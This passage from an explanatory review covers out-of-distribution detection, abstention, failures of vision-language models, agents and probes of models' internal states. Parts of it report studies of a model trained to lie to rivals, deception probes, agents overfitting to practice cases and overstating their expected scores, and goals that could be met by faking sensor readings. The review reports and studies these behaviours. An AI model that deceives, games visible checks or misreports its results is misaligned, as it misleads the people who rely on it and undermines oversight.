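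*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) raises a deeper objection to both methods, which is that density depends on how people choose to write a measurement down, even when every version contains the same information about the patient. Suppose a measurement r is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that every value has a density of 1. If the hospital stores r² instead, the density becomes 1/(2r), and large values look unusual. If it stores √r, the density becomes 2√r, and small values look unusual.

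Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable change of this kind can produce almost any ranking of the same cases. They conclude that developers who use density to find anomalies rely on assumptions about the form of the record and should state those assumptions.

### What users want to know

Li and colleagues argue that detectors answer the wrong question. A user wants to know whether a record came from a different distribution, but confidence measures doubt about the label, and distance measures whether the internal state is atypical. Density also falls short, because the answer depends on two distributions. Let q(x) be the density of unusual records and π their share of all records. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is unusual are

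πq(x) / ((1 − π)p(x)).

A density model estimates only p(x), the density of ordinary records. The best way to detect unusual records also depends on what they look like, which developers rarely know. In one of the team's examples, ordinary records follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unusual ones follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the ordinary records gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives 0.92 because it rates records as more unusual the further right they are. If the unusual records were centred on −2, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.08.

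Common fixes also have drawbacks. Developers can train a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unusual images, but when Li and colleagues did this, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%. That drop matters because developers would often prefer a model that classifies images from a new hospital correctly to one that rejects them.

Detectors can be useful despite this criticism. A doctor may care less about where an x-ray came from than about whether the model's prediction is wrong. A detection test counts a warning about an ambiguous but familiar x-ray as a false alarm, but the warning could alert her to a possible error.

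### A distance check that worked

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) reports a clear success. The paper reproduces a published world model, a model that predicts how its surroundings will change after an action. In the simulated task, a dot has to reach a goal, sometimes through a door between two rooms. To save time, Singh tested the models from three training runs in a small replica of the simulation, which looked almost the same as the original but had a different border and a narrower, higher door. In the replica, the models did worse than random actions.

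Singh had already run a standard check by training a probe, a simple model that estimates the dot's position from the internal state. The probe scored an R² of 0.9916, where 1 is perfect, but Singh tested it on images from the original simulation, so the score gave no information about the replica.

Singh then measured how far the internal state for each replica image was from the nearest internal state for a training image. The median distance was 61.03, compared with 0.01 in the original simulation and a typical spacing of 2.43 between neighbouring training images. Changing only how the simulation drew its images reproduced the poor results, which is strong evidence that the images caused them. Singh's software now measures this distance before every evaluation and withholds the success rate if the distance is above 1.0.

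The replica's images were about 25 times further away than normal, so we can't judge from this example how well the check would detect a subtle change. The check missed a different mistake, when Singh tested the original researchers' model with actions on the wrong scale. The model reached 46% of its goals instead of 84%, but the check passed because the images were normal. Singh found the error only by noticing that the dot often overshot its goal.

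### Predicting accuracy without labels

A hospital that adopts a model may have thousands of its own charts but no labels for them. Several methods try to predict the model's accuracy from such records. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled held-out records with confidence below it equals the model's error rate on those records. The predicted error on new data is the share of new records below the same threshold. For example, if a model is wrong on 8% of held-out charts, the threshold is set so that 8% of them fall below it. If 15% of the new hospital's charts fall below that threshold, the predicted error is 15%.

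In Garg and colleagues' experiments, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. But they also prove that no method can work for every kind of shift. Without further assumptions, old labelled data and new unlabelled records determine the new accuracy only if they also determine the new p(y|x). They do so under pure covariate shift, where p(y|x) stays the same, as long as the new records fall within the range of the old ones. They don't when an unrecorded variable changes p(y|x) without changing the records.

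*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for predicting model performance, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. It measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance. The table shows some of the results, including those for a method based on how often models agree with one another.

| New data | Confidence threshold | Agreement between models | Methods above 0.7, out of 10 |
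|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images with artificial damage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Objects against new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Newly collected ImageNet test set | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Wild animals at new camera locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Chest x-rays of women with disease | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods work well on artificial damage, which earlier studies had used most often, but much less reliably on many natural changes. Three test sets, including the chest x-rays, each consist of a group for which a shortcut tends to fail, and at most one method worked on each. Yu and colleagues suspect that the models are confidently wrong about such groups. In support, they found no similar collapse when they divided another dataset by category instead of by a shortcut.

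Even a correlation of 0.99 is of limited use to a hospital with only one model, because it shows that a method can rank many models correctly, not that its accuracy estimate for any one of them is close.

### Letting a model abstain

Developers can let a model answer only when its confidence is high and pass the other cases to a person. Suppose a model makes 800 errors on 10,000 held-out charts, and 600 of those errors are on the 2,000 charts where its confidence is lowest. If doctors handle those 2,000, the model makes 200 errors on the other 8,000, and its error rate falls from 8% to 2.5%.

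The threshold has to come from labelled data. *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (2022) describes a system that labels some records automatically and leaves the rest to people. The system considers only thresholds with enough records above them, so that a few labels that are right by chance can't justify a low threshold. It also allows an infinite threshold, in which case people label everything.

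Training can make abstention more likely on unfamiliar records. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) adds a penalty for confidence on a set of unlabelled records, some of which may resemble the training data. Let p be the true probability of a label for a record that appears in both sets, C the number of labels and λ now the strength of the penalty. The best prediction under this training is

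(p + λ/C) / (1 + λ).

With two labels, p = 0.95 and λ = 0.5, this is 0.80. If a record appears only in the unlabelled set, nothing offsets the penalty and the best prediction is 0.50. A threshold of 0.7 would separate the two kinds of record. This separation depends on the unlabelled set containing the kinds of unusual record that the model will later be given.

Abstention can also help with cases the model can't tell apart. In the example with two types of patient, the chance of the condition given the chart was 74% at the first hospital. If the model answers only when its confidence is at least 85%, it passes all of these patients to a doctor, who can ask about things the chart leaves out. But if the training data had contained only type a patients, the model's confidence would have been 90%, and it would have answered for type b patients too.

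### Which failures each tool addresses

| Tool | Unfamiliar record | Label differs from outcome | Indistinguishable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Often, if the score reflects the difference | No | No |
| Accuracy prediction | Under some kinds of shift | No | No |
| Abstention | If confidence falls | No | If the training data contained enough of both kinds |

None of these tools detects when the recorded label differs from the outcome of interest, because developers use that label to train the model and set its thresholds. For example, the model that predicted health costs could have been confident about every patient, and all their records could have resembled its training data.

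## Whether general-purpose models escape the limits of their inputs

A sepsis model works from a fixed list of chart fields, while a large language model can take in the whole chart, the nurse's notes, a photograph of a rash and the patient's own account of how she feels. A note may mention paracetamol even if the chart has no field for it, so a general-purpose model's input often leaves out fewer variables. But its developers still choose how to turn text and images into numbers, and telling whether a case is unlike the training data is much harder than with the sepsis model.

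### Out-of-distribution when nobody can list the training data

To measure how far a new record is from the training records, a tester needs the training records. Companies often disclose little about theirs, as Wang, Liu and colleagues point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026). They add that a general-purpose model has several training distributions. It learns first from a vast general collection, then from examples of instructions with good responses, and often from people's preferences between answers. In their definition, an input x is OOD for stage k if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for example if

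p_k(x) < τ_k

for some threshold τ_k. A programming request in an odd format might be ordinary by the standards of the first stage and unusual by those of the second. A failure on it would be a failure to follow the instruction, so supplying more facts wouldn't help.

This refinement is sensible, but nobody can compute p_k(x) for data they don't have. Wang and colleagues reply that a system needs only usable signs that it is handling an input badly. Such signs, however, are hard to get without labels.

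*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different definition of OOD for models that answer questions about images. Older tests used categories of object that were absent from the training data, but nobody can verify that absence for a model trained on a huge, unpublished collection. *OODBench* instead counts an object as OOD if it has little to do with the main scene or appears in an unusual form. Lin and colleagues find such objects with several models that score how well a picture matches a word. Objects that all the models flag go into a hard group, those that only some flag go into an easier one, and people check the results. Ten image-and-text models did worse on the resulting 40,000 yes-or-no questions, even though the objects belong to common categories.

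In these questions, the real object is familiar but its appearance in the record is unusual. How the objects were selected also makes the result less surprising, because objects that several image models match poorly to their names will probably be hard for other image models too, whatever was in their training data. Lin and colleagues found almost no overlap between their images and the training data of open models, but they couldn't check the closed models.

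### How current models do on easy questions

Testers can also look for failures directly, without examining the training data. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected questions that most people find easy. They wrote new ones that were simple to explain, needed no expertise and would make a model look absurd if it failed. They kept a question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong in four tries. The finished exam has 544 prompts, grouped into families of four close variants of the same question.

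The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When one success in several tries was enough, they passed every family. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants, they passed an average of 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time on each of four independent attempts gets all four right 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. The lower figure still matters to anyone who wants to automate a task and run it thousands of times. But Kelly and colleagues selected questions that a model had already failed, so the figure doesn't estimate how often models fail at everyday questions.

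Failures of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. One prompt shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with questions like these than with text and symbols. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the leading models have improved significantly on the exam over the last six months.

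### What happens to letters

These results suggest that the strongest models now make few mistakes with letters in typed text, although the overall scores don't measure that skill separately. The change is recent. On 28 April 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could count the r's in "strawberry", but TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple how many rs* (2026) reports that users soon found it failing on "cranberry". In June, Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, described Google's AI Overview finding p's in "Google". He recalls that most models in 2024 miscounted letters about half the time.

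The difficulty begins with the tokenizer, a program that splits text into pieces called tokens and replaces each with a number. Companies split text differently. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), Claude's tokenizer splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini's and Grok's split it into five.

Suppose a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry" and assigns them the numbers 4021 and 977 (both invented). The model receives those two numbers and looks up a list of learned values for each. Nothing in the numbers indicates that "straw" has one r and "berry" has two. The model can work out that the word has three only if it has learned how each token is spelled, perhaps from texts in which people spell words out.

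The tokens still determine every letter, unlike a chart with a missing field, which has lost information. The tokenizer's table can turn tokens 4021 and 977 back into "strawberry", so two different spellings never produce the same tokens. The lowest possible error for letter counting is therefore zero, and a model that miscounts is failing to use information that its input contains.

Experiments in *Byte Language Models* (2026) fit this explanation. Some models correctly replaced a letter in 78% to 95% of random strings but in only 17% to 32% of real words. Other models did both almost perfectly. One would expect these results if the first group receives common words as whole tokens and random strings as short fragments, while the second group receives text one byte at a time.

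Typing errors have a related effect. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that changing "reason" to "reaspn" can break a familiar token into rare fragments. A person hardly notices the typo, but the model's record of the word may change completely. This could explain why some models, as Cambridge Mathematics' *Can AI really do maths or is it just guessing cleverly* observes, count the r's in "strawberry" correctly but fail when someone deliberately misspells the word.

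Letter counting is also easy to test badly, because the length of a word, the set of letters in it and the letter being counted all give clues about the count. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) therefore measures how well simple predictors do with only those clues, and adds a version of the counting task in which the clues are useless.

### What happens to a picture

Shrinking an image can permanently remove information. Suppose a nurse photographs a prescription for 1.5 mg, and the decimal point is a black square two pixels wide. To save computation, the software shrinks the photograph to an eighth of its width and height by averaging each block of 8 × 8 pixels. Four of the 64 pixels in the block with the decimal point are black, so the new pixel is about 6% darker than the paper around it. Another prescription is identical except that it reads 15 mg and has a faint smudge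 that darkens the same block by the same amount. Both photographs produce the same small picture, so the model has to give the same answer for both.

Next, a network called an image encoder typically cuts the small picture into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. Rezaee (2026) notes in *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of 186 papers, that the encoder is typically trained beforehand and runs before the language model processes its output. The encoder can therefore discard details that a later question depends on. Lin and colleagues argue that training on pictures and text concentrates on the main objects in a scene, so the models learn less about things in the background.

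When a model fails on a picture, we usually can't tell whether the encoder lost the detail or the language model failed to use it. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) asked models how many dots an image contained. Grok 4.20 was reliable only up to about three dots, GPT-5 mini up to seven, and two Gemini models up to about 150. The images contain enough information, since some models can extract it. Switching off GPT-5 mini's reasoning cut its range from seven dots to two, so at least some of its limit comes from computation after the encoder.

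*HumanSightBench* (2026) found that none of eight models correctly answered 461 of its 2,876 questions about images, or 16%, in any of three runs. The benchmark's maintainers later added GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first in 11 of 21 visual abilities but did worse than an older rival model at perceiving colour. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models in July 2026 on puzzles that require looking at an image repeatedly, such as counting connected regions. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85, while three people averaged 96.1%. A person can look back at the image with a particular question in mind, which a single pass through an encoder doesn't allow. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may now be smaller.

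Current models can also do better than people on some spatial questions. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6% of questions about whether objects in real scenes were within a given distance, compared with 71.3% for people. On questions about relative position, the model scored 94.2% and people scored 87.2%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets, but the results make it hard to argue that image encoders generally lose spatial detail.

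### Questions that a model can answer without the image

A good score on a visual benchmark doesn't prove that the model used the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four then-leading models the questions from six benchmarks without the images or videos. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Luck explains only part of this, since a model that normally scores 70% on a four-choice test would keep 36% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

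Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest x-ray benchmark, without the x-rays. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how people and software had written the questions. The held-out questions contained the same patterns, so the usual test couldn't expose this shortcut. Removing the images exposed it, and any developer can easily do the same.

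Removing the images also showed that models often don't detect when one is missing. Asadi and colleagues asked questions about nonexistent images in 20 subject areas, and the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to diagnose missing images, Gemini 3 Pro commonly gave answers that included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose upload fails could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

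Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. Let Q be a question, V the image and A the answer. The best model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best model that uses it, and the difference is exactly

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" 95% of the time and the image always settles it. Using the image then saves only 0.29 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common. Training therefore gives the model little reason to use the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so nothing in training determines what the model should do with one.

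As a remedy, Ahmed and colleagues added such cases to the training data. They paired each question with its real image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind, and trained the models to decline to answer unless the image was the real one. Before this training, the ten models gave unsupported answers for 45% to 88% of the invalid images. Afterward, the range was 3% to 18%, and blank images no longer got any unsupported answers. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's x-ray, which show fewer signs of a mismatch.

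The training also made models decline valid images. In four runs of the same model with different random seeds, the rate of these refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25%, so a hospital would need to test the particular version it planned to use.

### The case for agents

The limits on what a model can infer from a record apply only when the record is fixed. A model that can ask questions, search for documents or take new measurements isn't bound by them. Asking each of the 1,000 patients with identical charts about paracetamol would reduce the lowest possible error rate from 30% to 18%, as adding a field for it would, if the patients answered accurately. A chatbot can ask that question without anyone redesigning the hospital's database.

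Wang and colleagues argue that this ability is essential for handling unfamiliar inputs. They identify two kinds of question that no practical adjustment to a model's parameters can solve. One kind depends on facts that were absent from the training data and from anything the model receives later, such as yesterday's news or a private document. The other needs exact computation beyond what the network can perform reliably. Their proposed solution is an agent that does four things:

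1. It diagnoses whether and how the input is unusual.
2. It chooses between different responses, such as adjusting the model, searching, using a calculator or referring the case to a person.
3. It can use at least one resource outside the model.
4. It checks the result, and tries another approach if the check fails.

If a doctor asks an agent about a new drug for a kind of patient its model has little information about, the agent could split up the question, look up the drug and find studies of similar patients. Wang and colleagues prove that adding outside resources never shrinks the set of inputs a system can handle, and enlarges it whenever the resources supply something the model lacks. They call this proof tautological. The proof shows that a suitable sequence of actions exists, but not that a real agent will find it.

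Tools already solve some of the older problems. One line of code can count the r's in "strawberry", and a program that can enlarge the original photograph can recover the decimal point in 1.5 mg. Rezaee objects that tools only move the computation outside the language model, so the model hasn't learned to do it. This is a fair point about the model's abilities, but it doesn't matter to a user who wants the right dose.

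The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026) gives a small example from South Korea's university entrance exam. A reporter gave three AI systems the papers as PDF files. Claude said the formulas arrived as garbled text, so it converted the pages into images and worked from those. It answered all 74 questions correctly. Perplexity's free version left two questions blank, explaining that it couldn't reliably recover a chart and a graph from the files. Both were sensible responses to damaged input, though the results aren't a fair ranking because the reporter didn't control the settings.

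### Whether an agent notices what is missing

Garbled formulas are easy to notice, but a normal temperature looks the same whether or not paracetamol produced it. Like a detector, an agent that has only the chart can't tell which patients to ask. If it asks a random share q of the 1,000 patients, the lowest possible error rate is 0.30 − 0.12q, so asking half of them lowers it from 30% to 24%.

An agent can get around this without noticing anything odd about the particular patient. General-purpose models learn from medical writing that charts often omit drugs taken at home, so an agent could ask every patient about them, as a careful doctor does. This is probably the best argument that broad training helps with indistinguishable cases, but it applies only to gaps that people have already written about. A similar agent at Thule in 1960 would have had to think of asking whether the moon was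 rising without any earlier writing to suggest the question.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents anticipate conditions they haven't been shown. Experts wrote 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, speeding up a database and rebuilding a machine part from drawings. Agents had 4 to 18 hours for each task and a set of cases to practise on. The researchers scored the agents' work on hidden cases that an engineer would expect from the task description. Where possible, they also scored it on the practice cases with the same rule.

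Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with 54.6% of the score that the researchers considered attainable. Across the 14 models, work scored an average of 18 points higher on the practice cases than on the hidden ones. Agents also forecast their hidden scores after each run, and those forecasts were 21 points too high on average. The gap depended on how the two sets of cases were related:

| Relation between practice and hidden cases | Average gap (points) | Share of the gap that agents expected |
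|---|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way | 10.6 | About a fifth |
| Practice cases come with their answers | 20.9 | About half |
| Hidden cases differ by design | 23.8 | About a quarter |

The gap was at most 3.1 points on five of the nine tasks in the first row, as one would hope for in an ordinary held-out test. Elsewhere, agents often fitted their work to the practice cases. GPT-6.1 Sol was supposed to speed up MicroPython, a compact version of Python, but it sped up the practice programs instead. Gemini 4 Argon wrote a program that rebuilt two example parts perfectly, but the program scored 0.14 and 0 out of 1 on two similar hidden parts with details that the examples lacked.

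The practice scores were still useful for choosing between versions. Ranking the 14 models by practice score gave almost the same order as ranking them by hidden score, with a correlation of 0.96. But the agents had trouble judging how far the chosen version would fall short on new cases.

Cole and colleagues gave agents an extra hour on two tasks and told some to keep a change only if it improved results on the practice cases. Those agents scored no higher than the others, because the checks used the same limited cases. Web search made no measurable difference either, since the agents usually didn't need it to find the relevant methods. In half the runs, the agent wrote that its work might not generalise, but its forecast was as overconfident as those in the other runs.

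This counts against, but doesn't refute, the proposal by Wang and colleagues, which relies on an agent diagnosing its own gaps and checking its own results. Cole and colleagues kept only tasks on which agents had struggled, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary engineering. The agents also had no client to ask about the hidden conditions, whereas trials with real users can show whether a chatbot asks for what it needs. An engineer rebuilding machine parts could request a third drawing, which might well expose the fault in a program that had scored perfectly on the first two, but she would do so only if she doubted that those two scores were enough.

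## Matching a model's internal states to things in the world

A tester who doubts a good score can examine the model's internal states. For example, a model that gives good directions in a city might have learned the street plan or only common routes, and it would need the street plan to direct a driver around a closed road.

A model's internal states can help show what it does with a record, such as whether it has worked out a location from a list of turns. They can't be used to distinguish between two patients with the same record.

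Some warning signs can be used without knowing what the internal states mean. Distance-based warnings, for example, only compare new states with old ones. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, measured how the states for each category of familiar image are spread out. They compared two published versions of each of 20 image models. The second version was always more accurate on familiar images, but the first did better on new categories when the second version's states were packed into fewer useful dimensions.

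To learn whether a model tracks a street, a planet or an illness, a tester has to match the model's internal states to those things. An internal state is a long list of unlabeled numbers, so the tester must supply the mapping.

### Probes

Singh's probe estimated a dot's position from internal states, but a probe can also be a simple classifier. Let h(x) be the internal state for record x, and let z be a fact the tester already knows, such as whether a statement is true (1) or false (0). A linear probe learns a list of weights v and a constant b so that

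v · h(x) + b

is positive when z = 1 and negative when z = 0. If the probe is accurate on held-out records, the internal states contain information about z on records of that kind.

A probe's success in predicting z doesn't show that the model uses the information. It also doesn't show that the probe detects z, because something else may have coincided with z in the probe's training data. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One of its neurons makes the Spanish translation masculine. If the neuron detects doctors, the model is choosing a gender based on profession, which may be a harmful bias, but if it detects men, there is no such bias. The training text fits both explanations, so a tester would need sentences about female doctors or men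 in other jobs to tell them apart.

Jayabahu produced this ambiguity in an experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). A prompt gives a language model a secret number, 0 or 1. When asked for the number, the model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. After training with rewards, a version of Google's Gemma 2 lied to rivals in every test. Jayabahu trained a probe to detect the secret number in conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC was 0.006, which is almost perfectly wrong.

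The probe was trained on conversations with allies, where the secret number and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so the training data can't determine which of them the probe detects. With rivals they are always opposites, so swapping the two labels turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, and the same probe detects the expected answer with an AUROC of 0.994. Its low score on the secret number therefore doesn't establish that the model had learned to hide the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation detected the secret number perfectly, so the information was still there. But that probe also had about twice as many examples, and it may only have found a copy of a number that the prompt stated outright.

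Ordinary validation does not expose the problem. In another of Jayabahu's tests, two probes were 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Probes generalize better when their training data is more varied. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that truth probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on other kinds of falsehood. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) similarly raised the average AUROC on unfamiliar writing styles to about 0.98 by adding more styles to the training data. Both methods require someone to know the right answer for enough different kinds of cases.

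### Learning Manhattan from taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn a street map from directions alone. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, computed routes between them, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. They then trained networks to predict the next direction. Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from routes that would be shortest if the streets had slightly different lengths, and some from random routes.

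The networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and a probe could usually identify the current intersection from among 4,580. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and end points.

A model can score well on choosing legal next moves without tracking the state of the board. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full. To tell two positions apart, a tester may have to compare which moves are legal many turns later.

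The team therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should allow exactly the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different situations, the model should identify continuations that are legal after only one of them. The table gives scores for both tests, where 100% is perfect, and the share of complete routes that were valid.

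| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Treats same situation alike | Tells different situations apart | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 50% chance of a detour at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 0% |
| Nearly shortest | 92% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 97% |

To create a detour, the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. For the network trained on shortest routes, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and a 10% chance cut it to 8%. Those routes average about 40 steps, so roughly a third of them would include a detour at the 1% rate. The fall to 69% therefore suggests that a single detour usually made a route invalid.

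A detour takes the network to places that a shortest route would not pass through, so its record of past turns is unlike those in training. The probe's 91% accuracy was measured on ordinary routes, so we can't tell from it whether the network's internal states stop encoding its location after a detour, or still encode it but the network fails to use it.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes implied. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when they could not explain a route without one. The maps had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. When the researchers instead added random errors to correct routes at the networks' error rate, the map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the false streets.

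The paper's most prominent map looks strange, but it came from the network trained on random routes, which had probably given it much more practice at recovering from odd turns. That network handled detours best, and 97% of its routes were still valid when half its turns were liable to be changed. A strange map is therefore weak evidence that a model will fail at a particular task. The detour test is more informative for anyone who wants to use the directions.

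### Learning gravity from orbits

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G m₁m₂ / r².

Newton's law of gravitation also applies to problems other than orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like this law. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, using only the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

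They then tested what the network could learn from a little new information by giving it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system and training it to predict the rest. It predicted them poorly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When the predictions came from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

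Their more general test, the inductive bias probe, doesn't train a classifier on internal states. It retrains the model on many small artificial datasets in which the answer depends only on the true state of the world, such as the position of the pieces in a board game. Let s(x) be the true state behind record x, and f_D the model after retraining on dataset D. If the model relies on the true state,

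P(f_D(x) = f_D(x′) | s(x) = s(x′))

should be high, and the same probability for records with different states should be much lower. An ordinary probe may find several quantities in the internal states without showing which of them the model relies on. Retraining shows which distinctions affect its guesses on a new task.

In the board game Othello, the networks' top-ranked moves were legal more than 99% of the time, but their predictions after retraining followed the true board only loosely. One network, retrained to reconstruct the board, often got squares wrong while still getting the set of legal moves right. The networks tended to make similar predictions for boards with the same legal moves. This makes sense because the original training only required them to predict legal moves.

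One weakness of the force experiment is that two planets of different mass can be indistinguishable by their recorded paths but experience different forces, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit when the sun is far heavier. The comparison method had an advantage because it was given the masses. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by revealing the force at two points in each test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose masses can be inferred from their paths, and again got a wrong formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, so the missing masses don't seem to be the whole explanation.

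Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, which the network represented as a list of numbers. The lists for neighbouring bins were unrelated at the start of training, so the network had to learn from data which bins were close together, and it only partly succeeded. The best linear probe for predicting position from those lists had an R² of 0.86, and distances calculated from such imprecise positions would be unreliable.

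The Stanford team used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use:

| Past positions available | Probe for force (R²) | Probe for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |

The network given a long history of positions seems to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, while the one given only two positions seems to compute something like Newton's force. The first network made better predictions, so a developer choosing by accuracy would pick it, even though its computation is less like Newton's.

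This is good evidence that the failure in 2025 was not inevitable for this type of network. But the new simulations had one planet and a sun of fixed mass, and the evidence comes from linear probes. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network with the force would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they didn't retrain it on new tasks as Vafa's team had done. They also point out that a probe can find only what a researcher already thinks to look for. Knowing what to look for is easy with gravity, which people have understood for centuries.

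Vafa and colleagues gave a smaller version of the force task to three leading language models of 2025, and they did similarly poorly. The researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, and much stronger models have appeared since.

### When a goal refers to an old model of the world

In the Manhattan and simulated solar system experiments, the researchers knew the right description of the world and checked whether a network matched it. Matching also matters when a system replaces its own description of the world, because people may have defined its goal in terms of the old description.

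de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of a system that has to keep a room at a certain temperature. Its programmers use classical physics and define temperature by the movement of atoms. The system then switches to a quantum description of the world, which might not mention atoms at all. Until someone translates the goal, the system has no way to judge whether it has succeeded. An ontology here means the set of things and states that a model of the world contains, so de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

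Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people want changes in the world, and a system might manipulate its readings instead.

His own proposal is to translate between states. Let U(s) be the value of state s in the old model, and let ψ(s | t) be the probability that state t in the new model corresponds to s. The value of t is then

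U′(t) = Σ ψ(s | t) U(s),

where the sum covers all the old states. To find ψ, a program also looks for a translation in the opposite direction, and tries to make each model able to simulate the other. It translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

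De Blanc tried this on a robot that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The robot believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers that it has five. The best of ten searches matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle square about equally between the two old inner squares. The goal therefore stayed at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. If the goal had been the second square from the left, the new second square would have had a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5.

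De Blanc says the method is improvised and would take too much computation for large models. It also relies partly on sensor readings, which could lead to a serious mistake. Suppose the old model has two states, "the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is gone". The new model adds a third, in which a thief has taken the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The old state that predicts the same picture is "the diamond is in the vault", so the method might match the theft to that state and treat it as a success.

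### Eliciting latent knowledge

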